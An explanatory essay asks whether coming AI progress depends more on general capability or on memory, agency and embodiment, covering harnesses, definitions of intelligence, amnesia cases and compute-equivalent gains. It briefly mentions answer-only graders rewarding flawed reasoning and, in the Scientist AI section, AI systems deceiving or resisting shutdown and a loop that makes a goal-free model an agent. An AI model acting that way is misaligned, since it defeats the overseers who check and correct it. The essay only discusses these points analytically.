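# Will the next phase of AI progress bring more intelligence, or added capacities such as memory, agency and embodiment?

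## The question, its terms and the competing answers

Most AI systems in wide use today run on a large language model, a program trained on an enormous amount of text to produce more text, one small piece at a time. Researchers and developers disagree about what will improve these systems most over the next few years. The largest gains may come from models that reason better and know more, or from capacities that the systems now lack or have only in weak form: lasting memory, the ability to learn during use and to work for long stretches without supervision, and a body.

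A recent case in mathematics illustrates the choice. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published results on open mathematical problems from an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, a paid version of the company's chatbot. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and released 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of results, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, would treat that claim as unverified until outsiders can use the model and repeat the results, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

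The results are uneven. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts for errors in less than 24 hours, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). About 42% of the main results came with a proof that a computer can check step by step, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Many of the results still appear to be real research mathematics.

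OpenAI did not say in its announcement whether the model carried anything over from one problem to the next. Systems of this kind usually start fresh. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, wrote of its own agents that each new session "begins with no memory of what came before", in a post that VentureBeat quoted. If the mathematics model works the same way, stronger reasoning might let it solve some of the thousands of problems it failed on and make fewer mistakes in the rest. Lasting memory might let it reuse a technique it had worked out days earlier, or keep the corrections that mathematicians sent in after the first batch. Which of these would improve it more, and would the answer be the same for a system that does office work or one that runs a robot?

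### How a language model learns

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects another. The weights start out random, and training gradually adjusts them until the network responds usefully to its input, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains. The weights hold everything the model retains from training. Developers normally stop changing them before release, so telling a chatbot that it did a good job doesn't change its weights.

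Training comes in stages. In pretraining, developers run huge quantities of text through the network and have it predict the next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. After each prediction, they adjust the weights slightly to make the correct token more probable, and they repeat this an immense number of times. The network learns grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning skill from this one task.

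Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the steps in high-scoring attempts more likely. The OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei described it to Scientific American as rewarding good behaviour and penalising bad.

The method works best where a computer can do the grading and the task can be run repeatedly from the same starting point, as in programming. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gives the example of a developer who removes a feature from a piece of software, makes a thousand identical copies of the project and sets a thousand copies of the model to restore it. *Big-Math* (2025), a paper on a collection of mathematics problems for such training, cites earlier research in which models trained by reinforcement learning coped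 better with unfamiliar problems than models trained to imitate worked solutions. It also cites a finding that reasoning models often reach the right answer through wrong steps. A grader that checks only the final answer will reward those attempts too.

A model in use can also hold information in its context window, which is the text it can take into account at one time: the user's request, any documents, and its own working so far. A model can learn a new fact or method within the window and apply it immediately, but it loses what it learned when the window is cleared. The largest windows hold about a million tokens, roughly the length of several long novels. Long jobs still exhaust that space, and performance declines well before the limit, according to the software engineer Addy Osmani in *Long-running Agents*.

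### How a model becomes an agent

On its own, a model only turns one text into another. To make it act, developers wrap it in software called a harness (or scaffold). The harness sends the model a task and a list of tools. The model replies with text that requests a tool, for example to run a program. The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the context window and calls the model again. This loop repeats until the task is finished or some limit stops it. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* separates the loop from the session, a permanent log of everything that has happened, and the sandbox, a contained environment where the model can run code and edit files. The model and these parts together form an agent. For programming agents, Osmani's *Agent Harness Engineering* repeats a formula common among engineers, that an agent equals a model plus a harness.

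A harness can also provide a kind of memory. AI Engineer (2026) describes an Anthropic design in which the first session turns a vague request, such as "build a Slack clone", into a list of features, a progress file and a code repository. Every later session begins by reading the progress file. The engineers chose the format of the feature list because their models were less likely to overwrite it. The model's weights don't change. The memory is a set of files, and its quality depends on what the last session wrote down.

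To compare systems, researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. When the research organisation Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics questions, the model may reason at length and run Python code, but it must submit its answer as a short Python function, and the run ends if the conversation passes a million tokens. A benchmark score therefore already depends on some tools and limits as well as on the model. Benchmarks also become too easy as models improve. In a July 2025 statement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison, an OpenAI researcher recalled that AI companies were still reporting scores on grade-school arithmetic problems in 2024, and that models had since exhausted two sets of high-school competition problems.

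### General capability and added capacities

General capability is whatever makes a model do better across many unrelated cognitive tasks at once. This is the most workable sense of "more intelligence" for present systems, though scholars define intelligence in several other ways. Epoch AI tries to measure general capability by combining many benchmarks into one scale, which it likens to an IQ test.

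An added capacity is something a system gains beyond better answers to a given input. Three of them dominate the debate:

- Memory lets a system draw on what happened in earlier sessions. Continual learning goes further, and means lasting improvement from experience after the main training is over. A system could remember every complaint about its work and still not get better at the work.
- Agency is the pursuit of a goal over many steps, where the system chooses its actions and corrects course without a person directing each one.
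- Embodiment is sensing and acting in the physical world through a body, such as a robot.

Any of these capacities can be external or trained-in. An external capacity comes from software or hardware around an unchanged model, such as a file that records its progress, a harness that runs it in a loop, or a robot arm whose existing control software accepts its written commands. A trained-in capacity comes from training the model's weights further, for example on long tasks or recordings of robot movements. The difference matters in practice because a programmer with no access to the weights can build a better harness in weeks.

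Memory is difficult to add through training because adjusting a network's weights to teach it something new can erase what it knew before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* sorts the proposed remedies into three groups: replaying old data alongside the new, limiting changes to the weights that matter most for old skills, and adding capacity to the network for each new skill.

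### The competing answers

On the scaling view, the next gains come mainly from more general capability, and the other capacities follow from it. Patel, who doubts this view, describes it as the main research bet of the AI companies. They train models on millions of gradable tasks in thousands of environments and expect general skill to result, including the ability to make progress on an open-ended job for weeks despite errors and ambiguity. New employees often need six months to become useful. If six months of experience fits into a model's context window, and the model learns well enough inside it, its weights may not need to change after release. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said there is some evidence that continual learning is "not as difficult as it seems", according to Transformer. If the scaling view is right, each new generation of models, built by broadly the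 same method, should improve on long jobs that rely heavily on memory about as fast as on tests. The models should also improve in fields for which nobody built a training environment.

The added-capacities view holds that general capability is no longer the main limit. Patel compares today's model to a brilliant graduate student who receives ever more classroom case studies but never does an internship. He argues that the most useful lessons appear only in deployment, such as how a particular organisation works and which mistakes the model tends to make there. Nobody can rerun an election or a court case a thousand times to see which move won it. He concludes that the model's weights must be updated with this experience. Osmani emphasises external capacities instead. He writes that engineers blame the model for a failure and wait for the next version, when most of the room for improvement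 is in the harness, the software around the model. Both positions imply that scores on self-contained problems will keep rising while work that depends on months of familiarity with one place improves much less. When better memory or agency arrives, performance on that work should jump even if the model's general capability has barely changed.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed hold a more radical view, the new-learner view, that the present kind of model should be replaced with a system that learns differently. They have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton puts language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence. The argument rests on their "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is so much more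 complex than any agent or simulator that an agent's picture of it is always approximate and always needs updating. They also say that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable", though they have a commercial interest in the claim. If they are right, language models should level off in settings that keep changing, however large the models become and whatever memory software surrounds them, and a continual learner should eventually overtake them there. Patel's complaint sounds similar, but he asks for a smaller change, in which existing models learn from their deployment.

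Another objection to the question is that general capability and added capacities cannot be cleanly separated. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks too early as it neared the end of its context window, so its engineers had the harness clear the context at intervals. Claude Opus 4.5, the next model they tried, did not have this habit, and the resets became "dead weight". Some added capacities are also useful only once a model is capable enough to use them. The same engineers began with a single working environment per agent because earlier models could not manage several.

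Training can also blur the line between intelligence and added capacities. In July 2025 OpenAI announced a strong mathematics result and a general-purpose agent in the same week, and its researcher Jerry Tworek said both came from the same reinforcement learning system, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025). If the objection holds, the benefit of a given memory system or harness should vary greatly with the model inside it. Attempts to assign each source a fixed share of progress should then give different results depending on which source the experimenter changes first.

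Rising benchmark scores are compatible with all four answers, so on their own they settle little.

### The phases so far

From about 2020 to 2024, most of the visible progress came from larger pretraining runs. Developers still trained models to predict the next token, but used more text, bigger networks and more computing power, as OpenAI did between GPT-3 in 2020 and GPT-4 in 2023.

Reasoning models followed in late 2024, starting with OpenAI's o1. Developers used reinforcement learning to train these models to write out their reasoning at length before answering, and found that longer reasoning often gave better answers. The Decoder quotes the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown as saying in July 2025 that o1 had reasoned for seconds, the company's Deep Research tool for minutes, and its newest experimental model for hours. OpenAI says this experimental model solved five of the six problems at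 the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad without tools, in two sessions of four and a half hours each.

Long-running agents became prominent during 2025 and 2026, while work on reasoning continued. In April 2026 InfoQ (2026) described an Anthropic harness in which one agent builds a web page and another opens, tests and criticises it, for five to fifteen rounds and sometimes up to four hours. On 29 September OpenAI presented agents that can "take on ongoing responsibilities", according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). The Geek's *OpenAI открыла доступ к персональному ИИ-агенту Dots подписчикам ChatGPT Plus* reports that OpenAI's personal agent Dots, introduced that month, works in the background on its own cloud computer, for instance watching for price drops or looking for flats, and needs the user's approval before it buys anything. In mid-November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra.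 ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6.2 Astra」発表 表計算やスライドに強いシゴデキAI* reports that, by OpenAI's own figures, the model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of multi-step professional jobs, at less than a third of the cost per task.

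## Conceptual arguments: parts of intelligence or additions to it

By late 2026, developers were selling agents that work for hours and keep notes between sessions. Whether these agents are more intelligent than the chatbots of 2023, or mostly better equipped, depends partly on how intelligence is defined. If memory counts as part of intelligence, every improvement in memory is an improvement in intelligence, and some of the dispute between the scaling view and the added-capacities view is about what the word "intelligence" means.

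Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* lists eight kinds of definition that a 2023 Google DeepMind paper found for the term, ranging from passing as human in conversation to doing economically valuable work. The five definitions below treat memory, agency and the body quite differently.

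### Five definitions

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, condensed many informal definitions into one: intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives a probability for each possible next action.
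- μ is an environment, which answers each action with an observation and a reward between 0 and 1.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in μ.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- Υ(π), the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

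The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with each extra bit, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts about a thousand times as much as one that takes 20. Legg and Hutter chose this weighting to reward agents that use Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low Υ because it can only play chess, which is one fairly complicated environment among infinitely many.

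Legg and Hutter's formula for intelligence requires an agent that acts and a reward for it to pursue. They allow that something without an objective might have some abstract intelligence, but think that intelligence would be unobservable and have no practical consequence.

An agent's memory is part of π. In one of their examples, the agent earns a reward only when its action differs from its previous one, so it does best by alternating between "up" and "down". An agent that keeps no record of its last action can't learn this, but one with a slightly longer record can, so it has a higher Υ. Planning also raises Υ. In another example, an agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward, or climb for no reward and collect a larger one on the way down. An agent that considers only the next reward has no reason to climb. A body plays no part, because the agent and environment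 exchange only symbols.

A model and its harness together also form a rule that turns a history into an action. If the harness keeps useful notes, the pair has a higher Υ than the model alone, so on this definition any memory or planning that helps counts as more intelligence. The formula requires little agency, because printing an answer is an action. A system that only answers questions therefore qualifies as an agent, although it does badly in environments where rewards take many steps to reach.

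Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the focus on decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor to justify the weights. With other weights, the environments that reward a long memory could count for much more or much less.

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued in his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* that developers can achieve a high score on any fixed task with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given its prior knowledge and amount of practice. By this definition, if two systems become equally good at an unfamiliar puzzle, one after three examples and the other after three million, the first is far more intelligent.

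On Chollet's account, intelligence consists entirely of learning, but what is learned need not last. Someone who learned to solve a puzzle from three examples and forgot how overnight would have lost the skill but kept the ability to acquire it. Chollet's original test involved working out a hidden rule from a few examples of small grids of coloured squares, which required neither a body nor sustained action. A language model that picks up a new method within its context window already shows some intelligence in his sense, and lasting memory would be an addition to it.

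*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores AI on ten abilities, worth 10 points each. It adapts these from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, which psychologists built from a century of statistics on how people's test scores vary together.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
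|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Long-term memory storage is the only ability on which both models scored zero. The sample questions are about ordinary things, such as the name of a person the system met yesterday. Hendrycks and colleagues call this lack of memory "amnesia". They think developers disguise it by loading everything into a very long context window, which takes a lot of computation and fails when a job involves days or weeks of accumulated material.

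GPT-5 scored 57 out of 100, and memory storage accounts for only 10 of the 43 missing points. A perfect score for memory storage would have raised its total to 67. The other 33 missing points were mostly in speed, vision, working memory and retrieval, which includes avoiding invented facts. Agency and embodiment account for almost none of the gap. Planning is worth a single point, which GPT-5 earned, and Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical abilities because they want to measure the mind and not "its actuators or sensors".

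That arithmetic depends on giving every ability the same weight. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) asks whether a system that retains nothing from one session to the next can be generally intelligent, however well it does on other abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues partly agree. They write that a system that scores 90% overall but has no memory storage would be functionally impaired, and they recommend publishing the scores for every ability.

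*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) applies a geometric mean to the same scores. An ordinary average lets a strength make up for a weakness, but a geometric mean multiplies the scores together, so a single zero sharply lowers the result. GPT-5 scored 100, 0, 25 and 50 on the four parts of working memory. The ordinary average is 43.8 and the geometric mean, as the paper computes it, is 1.9. The averaging rule therefore determines whether memory counts as a tenth of intelligence or as close to a precondition for it. All these figures describe models up to August 2025 and do not show the level of GPT-6 Astra.

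Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind separated capability from autonomy in their 2023 paper *Levels of AGI*. They rate a system's capability against skilled adults, and a "competent" system performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. A second scale describes how people use the system, from a tool through a consultant and a collaborator to an agent that works by itself. Greater capability makes the higher levels of autonomy possible, but a very capable system can still serve as a tool. Their definition requires the ability to learn new skills but not the ability to do physical tasks, so it includes a form of learning in intelligence and leaves out agency and embodiment.

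OpenAI's charter, by contrast, makes agency part of AGI, which it defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", according to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*. A system that answered every question better than the experts but never worked by itself might meet Morris and colleagues' definition but not the charter's. The wording has commercial consequences because, under an October 2025 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, an expert panel must verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI.

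### Whether intelligence needs a body

None of these definitions requires a body, which a long tradition in AI and philosophy considers a mistake. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991) that researchers should build simple but complete creatures that sense and act in the real world, and add more complex behaviour layer by layer. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (Ma and Narayanan, 2026) summarises his position as the claim that intelligence needs only perception and action, and that internal models of the world just make it more practical.

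The main philosophical basis for this case is the symbol grounding problem, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad set out in 1990. Someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese would find that every entry leads only to more characters, never to the things they refer to. Harnad's solution was to tie some basic words to sensory input and build the others from them. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes by sight can learn what a zebra is from a description. A language model trained only on text seems to be in the same position as the dictionary reader, although it has far more text to learn from.

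One commenter on the philosophy blog post *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (Leiter Reports, 2026) cited tests in which models drew a convincing possum but attached labels such as "ear" to the wrong body parts. Another attributed the errors to vision components that developers had trained separately and attached afterwards, and he expected models to pass the tests within one to three years. A third wrote that language models decide legal cases more like law students than like judges, because judges leave some of their reasons out of their written opinions. That is a gap in what text can teach. A body wouldn't fill it, but months in a courthouse might, so the example supports learning on the job more than it supports embodiment.

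*NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of neuroscientists and AI researchers, hypothesises that embodiment is necessary for general intelligence, though perhaps not sufficient. It points out that the only agreed examples of intelligent agents have bodies, and that human behaviour is evolutionarily continuous with that of octopuses and chimpanzees. An agent that explores a complex environment also gets rewards and punishments that mean something to it, which helps it adapt when the environment changes.

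The argument from known examples is weak. Everything agreed to be intelligent is also made of living cells, but few people conclude that intelligence requires cells. Ma and Narayanan make much the same objection. Fellous and colleagues also count simulated systems as embodied, so their hypothesis could be right without the next phase of progress needing robots. They require an embodied system to be autonomous and to keep an identity over time, so their "embodiment" already includes a good deal of agency and some persistence.

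Ma and Narayanan agree with Harnad that symbols need grounding, but argue that a body is not the only way to provide it. By grounding they mean consistent ties to something outside the symbols, which they think a digital environment can supply. For example, a programming agent that claims its code will sort a list can check by running the code. They define intelligence as motivation, prediction, an understanding of causes and learning from experience, and argue that a system without a body can have all four. Their example is a language model that moves around the internet, keeps its memory in files and tries to earn money, with a person to handle tasks such as identity checks. They concede that a body may be necessary for physical intuition, and that AI will probably become intelligent through embodiment first, because a rich and consistent digital world is hard to build. They also acknowledge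 that other definitions of intelligence could lead to other conclusions.

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), a group of two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist, reply more boldly that current language models already have general intelligence by reasonable standards. Their argument appears in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*. In a passage reproduced in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they write that people would attribute intelligence to a disembodied alien that communicated by radio, or to a brain kept alive in a vat. They add that Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and that his physical limits did not lessen his intelligence. They say that requiring a body only of AI is an anthropocentric bias.

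Philosophers replied within days. Daniel Story noted in the Daily Nous discussion that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. Since this definition makes humans the standard, they have little ground to call it anthropocentric to ask about tasks that involve moving. They could answer that motor control isn't cognitive, but that only settles the matter by definition, as Hendrycks and colleagues do. Will Conner objected that few experts think bodies are special in themselves. He argued that feedback from an environment matters instead, and that Hawking had both a body and plenty of feedback.

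Hawking fell ill at about 21, after a childhood of walking and handling things. His case is good evidence that an adult can keep a powerful mind after losing almost all movement, but it can't show that a mind could develop without a body. Language models are better evidence on that point. They have learned mathematics, programming and law without bodies of their own, although people with bodies wrote the text they learned from. So a system doesn't need a body to perform well in those fields. Whether it needs one for physical skill is an open question, and robot trials can test that more directly than thought experiments.

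Some critics deny that performance is evidence of intelligence. The philosopher Tim Maudlin pointed out that a large enough table of prepared answers could pass any typed test without being intelligent. In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argues that the known mechanism by which language models generate text is enough to explain their behaviour, so there is no need to suppose they are intelligent. If these critics are right, "intelligence" is the wrong word for what present systems have. We can still ask what will improve these systems next, because general capability is defined here by performance.

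### Whether intelligence needs goals

Chen and colleagues treat goals much as they treat bodies, arguing that autonomy matters for moral responsibility but is not part of intelligence. They accept that even a programming agent typically starts work only when a user gives it a task. But they argue that the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a system that answers accurately whenever consulted, would be intelligent without ever starting anything.

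Conner finds it plausible that a generally intelligent system must form new goals in unfamiliar situations and adapt as it pursues them. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that the original standards for AGI included autonomous, goal-directed behaviour, and that present models lack persistent goals and rely on people to formulate, check and correct their work. Part of this criticism is becoming outdated. If OpenAI's account of its October mathematics results is accurate, nearly every paper needed only a single prompt, though OpenAI still supplied the problems.

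The oracle example assumes that a system could answer every question accurately without pursuing anything, which is the point in dispute. In 2025 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and his colleagues proposed a design for such a system, called Scientist AI. One part would generate theories to explain the available data, and the other would use them to give probable answers to questions. Both parts would track their uncertainty, and neither would have goals in the world. Bengio's motive is safety, since a system without goals has no reason to deceive anyone or resist being switched off.

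The idea is coherent, and simpler systems already work this way. A weather model, for example, forecasts storms without acting to cause them. Experiments are more difficult, because a scientist must choose what to measure next. Scientist AI could estimate which experiment would best distinguish two theories and leave people to run it. But a programmer could also write a loop that queries it for the best next step towards some goal, carries out that step and repeats. This loop, the same one a harness runs, would turn Scientist AI into an agent without changing the model. The ease of the conversion is a problem for Scientist AI as a safety measure, unless somebody controls who can use it. It also supports the conceptual claim, because agency is clearly an addition if a short program can supply it.

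In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the essayist Gwern Branwen compared agents with "tools", systems that only compute and advise. He argued that companies will prefer agents because an agent doesn't have to wait for a person to approve each step. He also argued that agents will be more intelligent, because they can choose which data to collect, which calculations to run and how much effort to spend on each problem.

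The commercial argument is persuasive but has little to do with intelligence. A company might prefer a quick, mediocre agent to a brilliant adviser it has to meet with before every decision. The argument about learning is more relevant, and reasoning models partly support it. Developers improved them through reinforcement learning on the models' own attempts, and the models also reason for longer on some problems than on others. However, the models make all these choices within their own reasoning and need no continuing goal in the outside world to do so.

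Agency therefore covers several abilities. One is choosing the next step in a proof. Gwern is right that this is part of intelligence, because a model that couldn't do it would also lose most of its reasoning. Another is starting work without a request. Bengio is right that this is an addition, since a mathematics model that never did it would prove the same theorems. The ability to stay with one task for days falls between these two and attracts most of the commercial interest. We can't tell by argument alone how much of that ability comes from the model and how much from the harness.

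### A case of amnesia with intact reasoning

Memory is easier to test than agency, because illness sometimes removes it and leaves other abilities in place. *Impaired spatial and non-spatial configural learning in patients with hippocampal pathology* describes P01, a 24-year-old man who had been studying for a PhD when brain inflammation damaged both his hippocampi, the structures people need to form lasting memories of events. Afterwards he had a verbal IQ of 116, which is high average. His language, perception and executive function (the ability to plan and control one's own thinking) were normal, but he had to abandon his degree because of his memory.

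Memory looks like an addition to intelligence in the test scores, because reasoning survived the loss of most of it. The unfinished degree makes memory look necessary for research. Both can be true because an IQ question takes a few minutes and includes all the information needed to answer it, while a thesis takes years and each month's work builds on the last. A language model with no memory between sessions should show the same pattern, as the added-capacities view predicts.

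Memory for events seems unnecessary even for acquiring language, reading and number skills. P01's case can't show this, because he became ill as an adult and his reasoning might have needed memory while it was developing, as Hawking's might have needed a body. *Semantic memory in developmental amnesia* describes people with damage to both hippocampi, in most cases from around birth. As children, their speech, vocabulary and early schoolwork were normal for their age. Later they lost their belongings, forgot family holidays and couldn't remember the subjects covered in class.

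Memory and intelligence are not perfectly separate. *Memory as Social Glue* reports on K.C., a man with amnesia after a motorcycle accident whose general intellect, working memory and executive function remained intact. He could no longer re-experience or imagine events in his own life, so he had apparently lost some ability to picture a personal future along with his memory of the past. *Short-term retention of relational memory in amnesia revisited* reports that people need an intact hippocampus to remember accurately how items relate to one another, even for a short time. That ability is closer to reasoning than to recalling personal events.

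In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagine Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes down everything he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, as another person would recall it. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook is part of Otto's mind, provided that he always has it with him, can consult it easily and trusts its contents without checking. They argue that if a process would count as thinking inside the head, it should also count outside it. Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa replied that a close connection to a mind doesn't make an object part of it.

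The progress file in Anthropic's harness meets the conditions Clark and Chalmers set for Otto's notebook fairly well, since every later session starts from it and the model generally relies on it. They would therefore have some reason to call the file part of the system's mind. On Legg and Hutter's formula, the file adds to the system's intelligence if it helps the system earn more reward. Hendrycks and colleagues deny that looking up stored documents can replace the memory a person builds from experience. The disagreement is partly about where the system ends. One commenter on Leiter Reports argued that "an LLM" has no natural boundary, and that companies and users draw one for convenience.

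A notebook also differs from human memory in what it preserves. *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* reports that patients with amnesia perform normally or nearly so on many tests of implicit learning, which doesn't depend on conscious recall. They can improve at something and forget having practised it. An agent with a notebook and fixed weights is in the opposite position, because it has a record of the practice but gains only what it can get from reading that record. Written notes may be enough for facts and decisions, but they are a poor substitute for skill that is hard to put into words, such as a sense of which arguments a particular judge will accept.

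### The removal test

These cases suggest a test that doesn't require prior agreement on what intelligence is. A capacity is an addition to the extent that removing it leaves the other abilities unchanged. The tester lists those abilities and measures them before and after removing the capacity. The result depends on which abilities are listed. P01's memory was an addition for an IQ test but close to a necessity for a doctorate, so the list should include long projects as well as short questions.

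An external capacity is easy to test by removing it. An experimenter can delete the notes file, or allow the model one reply instead of a loop, and repeat the same tasks. The main danger is that something else compensates for the missing capacity. If the whole job fits into the context window, deleting the notes will appear to do no harm, but the experimenter will learn little about a job that lasts a month.

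A capacity learned in training is harder to remove, because no one can cut it cleanly out of the weights. The fair comparison is between two models trained identically except for the part that produces the capacity, but few organisations can afford to train a large model twice. This comparison would also show whether the capacity matters during development, which Hawking's case leaves open. For example, one model could train on recordings of robot movements and the other on an equal amount of different data. If the second model does just as well on written questions about space and objects, the robot data are an addition for those questions, even if they help with physical tasks.

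## Models of progress: how capability and added capacities combine

A removal test shows how much a system depends on a capacity today. To predict what will improve systems next, we also need a model of how general capability and added capacities combine. Their effects might add up, a lot of one might make up for a lack of the other, or each might be nearly useless alone. Since 2023 several researchers have tried to work this out, usually by converting every kind of improvement into one unit.

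### Compute, algorithms and "unhobbling"

The best-known attempt is *Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024). Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, divided the progress between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023 into three parts:

- Compute: by Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI used roughly 3,000 to 10,000 times as much computation to train GPT-4 as GPT-2.
- Algorithmic efficiency: better methods reach the same performance with less computation. Aschenbrenner put this gain at 10 to 100 times.
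- Unhobbling: changes that let a model use abilities it already has. His examples include training on human feedback, step-by-step reasoning, tools, scaffolds and longer context windows.

He multiplied the first two to get "effective compute", which grew by a factor of between 30,000 and a million over those four years. He expected it to grow by a further factor of about 100,000 by the end of 2027.

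This calculation does not include unhobbling. To explain the term, Aschenbrenner asks the reader to imagine having to answer a hard mathematics problem with the first thing that comes to mind. Early language models had to work this way, and did much better once users let them write out their steps. He also cites tests of GPT-4 on a set of agent tasks by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The base model completed 5% of the tasks, the version OpenAI first released completed 20%, and a version with better training, tools and scaffolding completed nearly 40%.

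Much of Aschenbrenner's essay supports the added-capacities view, though people often remember it as a case for scaling. He compared GPT-4 to a bright new employee who arrived five minutes ago and hasn't read any of the company's documents. He complained that models had no long-term memory, couldn't use a computer and couldn't go away for a day to work on something. He thought an AI that could do a remote worker's job would need a somewhat better base model than GPT-4, "possibly not even that much better". Agents now use computers and work for hours, though their long-term memory still consists mostly of notes.

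Critics objected that unhobbling has no natural unit, unlike computation, which can be measured by counting arithmetic operations. Aschenbrenner concedes that unhobbling is the hardest of the three parts to quantify, and he labels his chart of them a rough illustration.

A deeper problem with the metaphor is that if a model fails at a task and later succeeds with extra training, a believer in unhobbling can always say the ability was there all along. But Aschenbrenner's own discussion of long projects sounds more like a description of acquiring an ability than releasing one. He notes that the internet contains very few records of someone's complete reasoning over a month of work, so models would need "a new kind of training" to learn the skill.

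His arithmetic also depends on an assumption about how the parts combine. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) describes the decomposition as multiplicative, with compute and algorithms each contributing about a threefold gain per year (half a factor of ten) and unhobbling contributing more. In a multiplicative model, a given improvement multiplies effective compute by the same amount regardless of model size. This assumption makes forecasting easier but may well be false.

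### Pricing an enhancement in training compute

Aschenbrenner took some of his figures for unhobbling from a survey by Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They wanted to compare enhancements that help with different tasks, such as a calculator and a web browser. Their common currency is the compute-equivalent gain, which they calculate in four steps:

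1. Measure the performance of a model trained with an amount of compute C, without the enhancement.
2. Measure the performance of the same model with the enhancement.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute that an unenhanced model would need to match the enhanced one.
4. Divide C′ by C.

If a model with a calculator does as well as a model that took five times as much compute to train, the calculator's gain is 5. Most of the enhancements surveyed had gains above 5, and many had gains above 20. The table gives some of the estimates.

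| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of each use, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model to call five tools, including a calculator and a search engine | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% | Same |
| Retrieving similar text from a database | Over 43 on one dataset, lower on others | Under 3.3% | Up to 1.1 times |
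| Asking the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| An agent that searches over possible programs | Over 10 on a programming benchmark | None | About 80 times |
| A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 times |

Most figures are lower bounds because Davidson and colleagues used published cases where a small enhanced model beat a larger plain one, instead of running experiments. In the last row, a model with 6 billion weights, with a second model checking its answers, beat one with 175 billion weights. Training the larger model took about 26 times as much compute, so the gain was at least 26.

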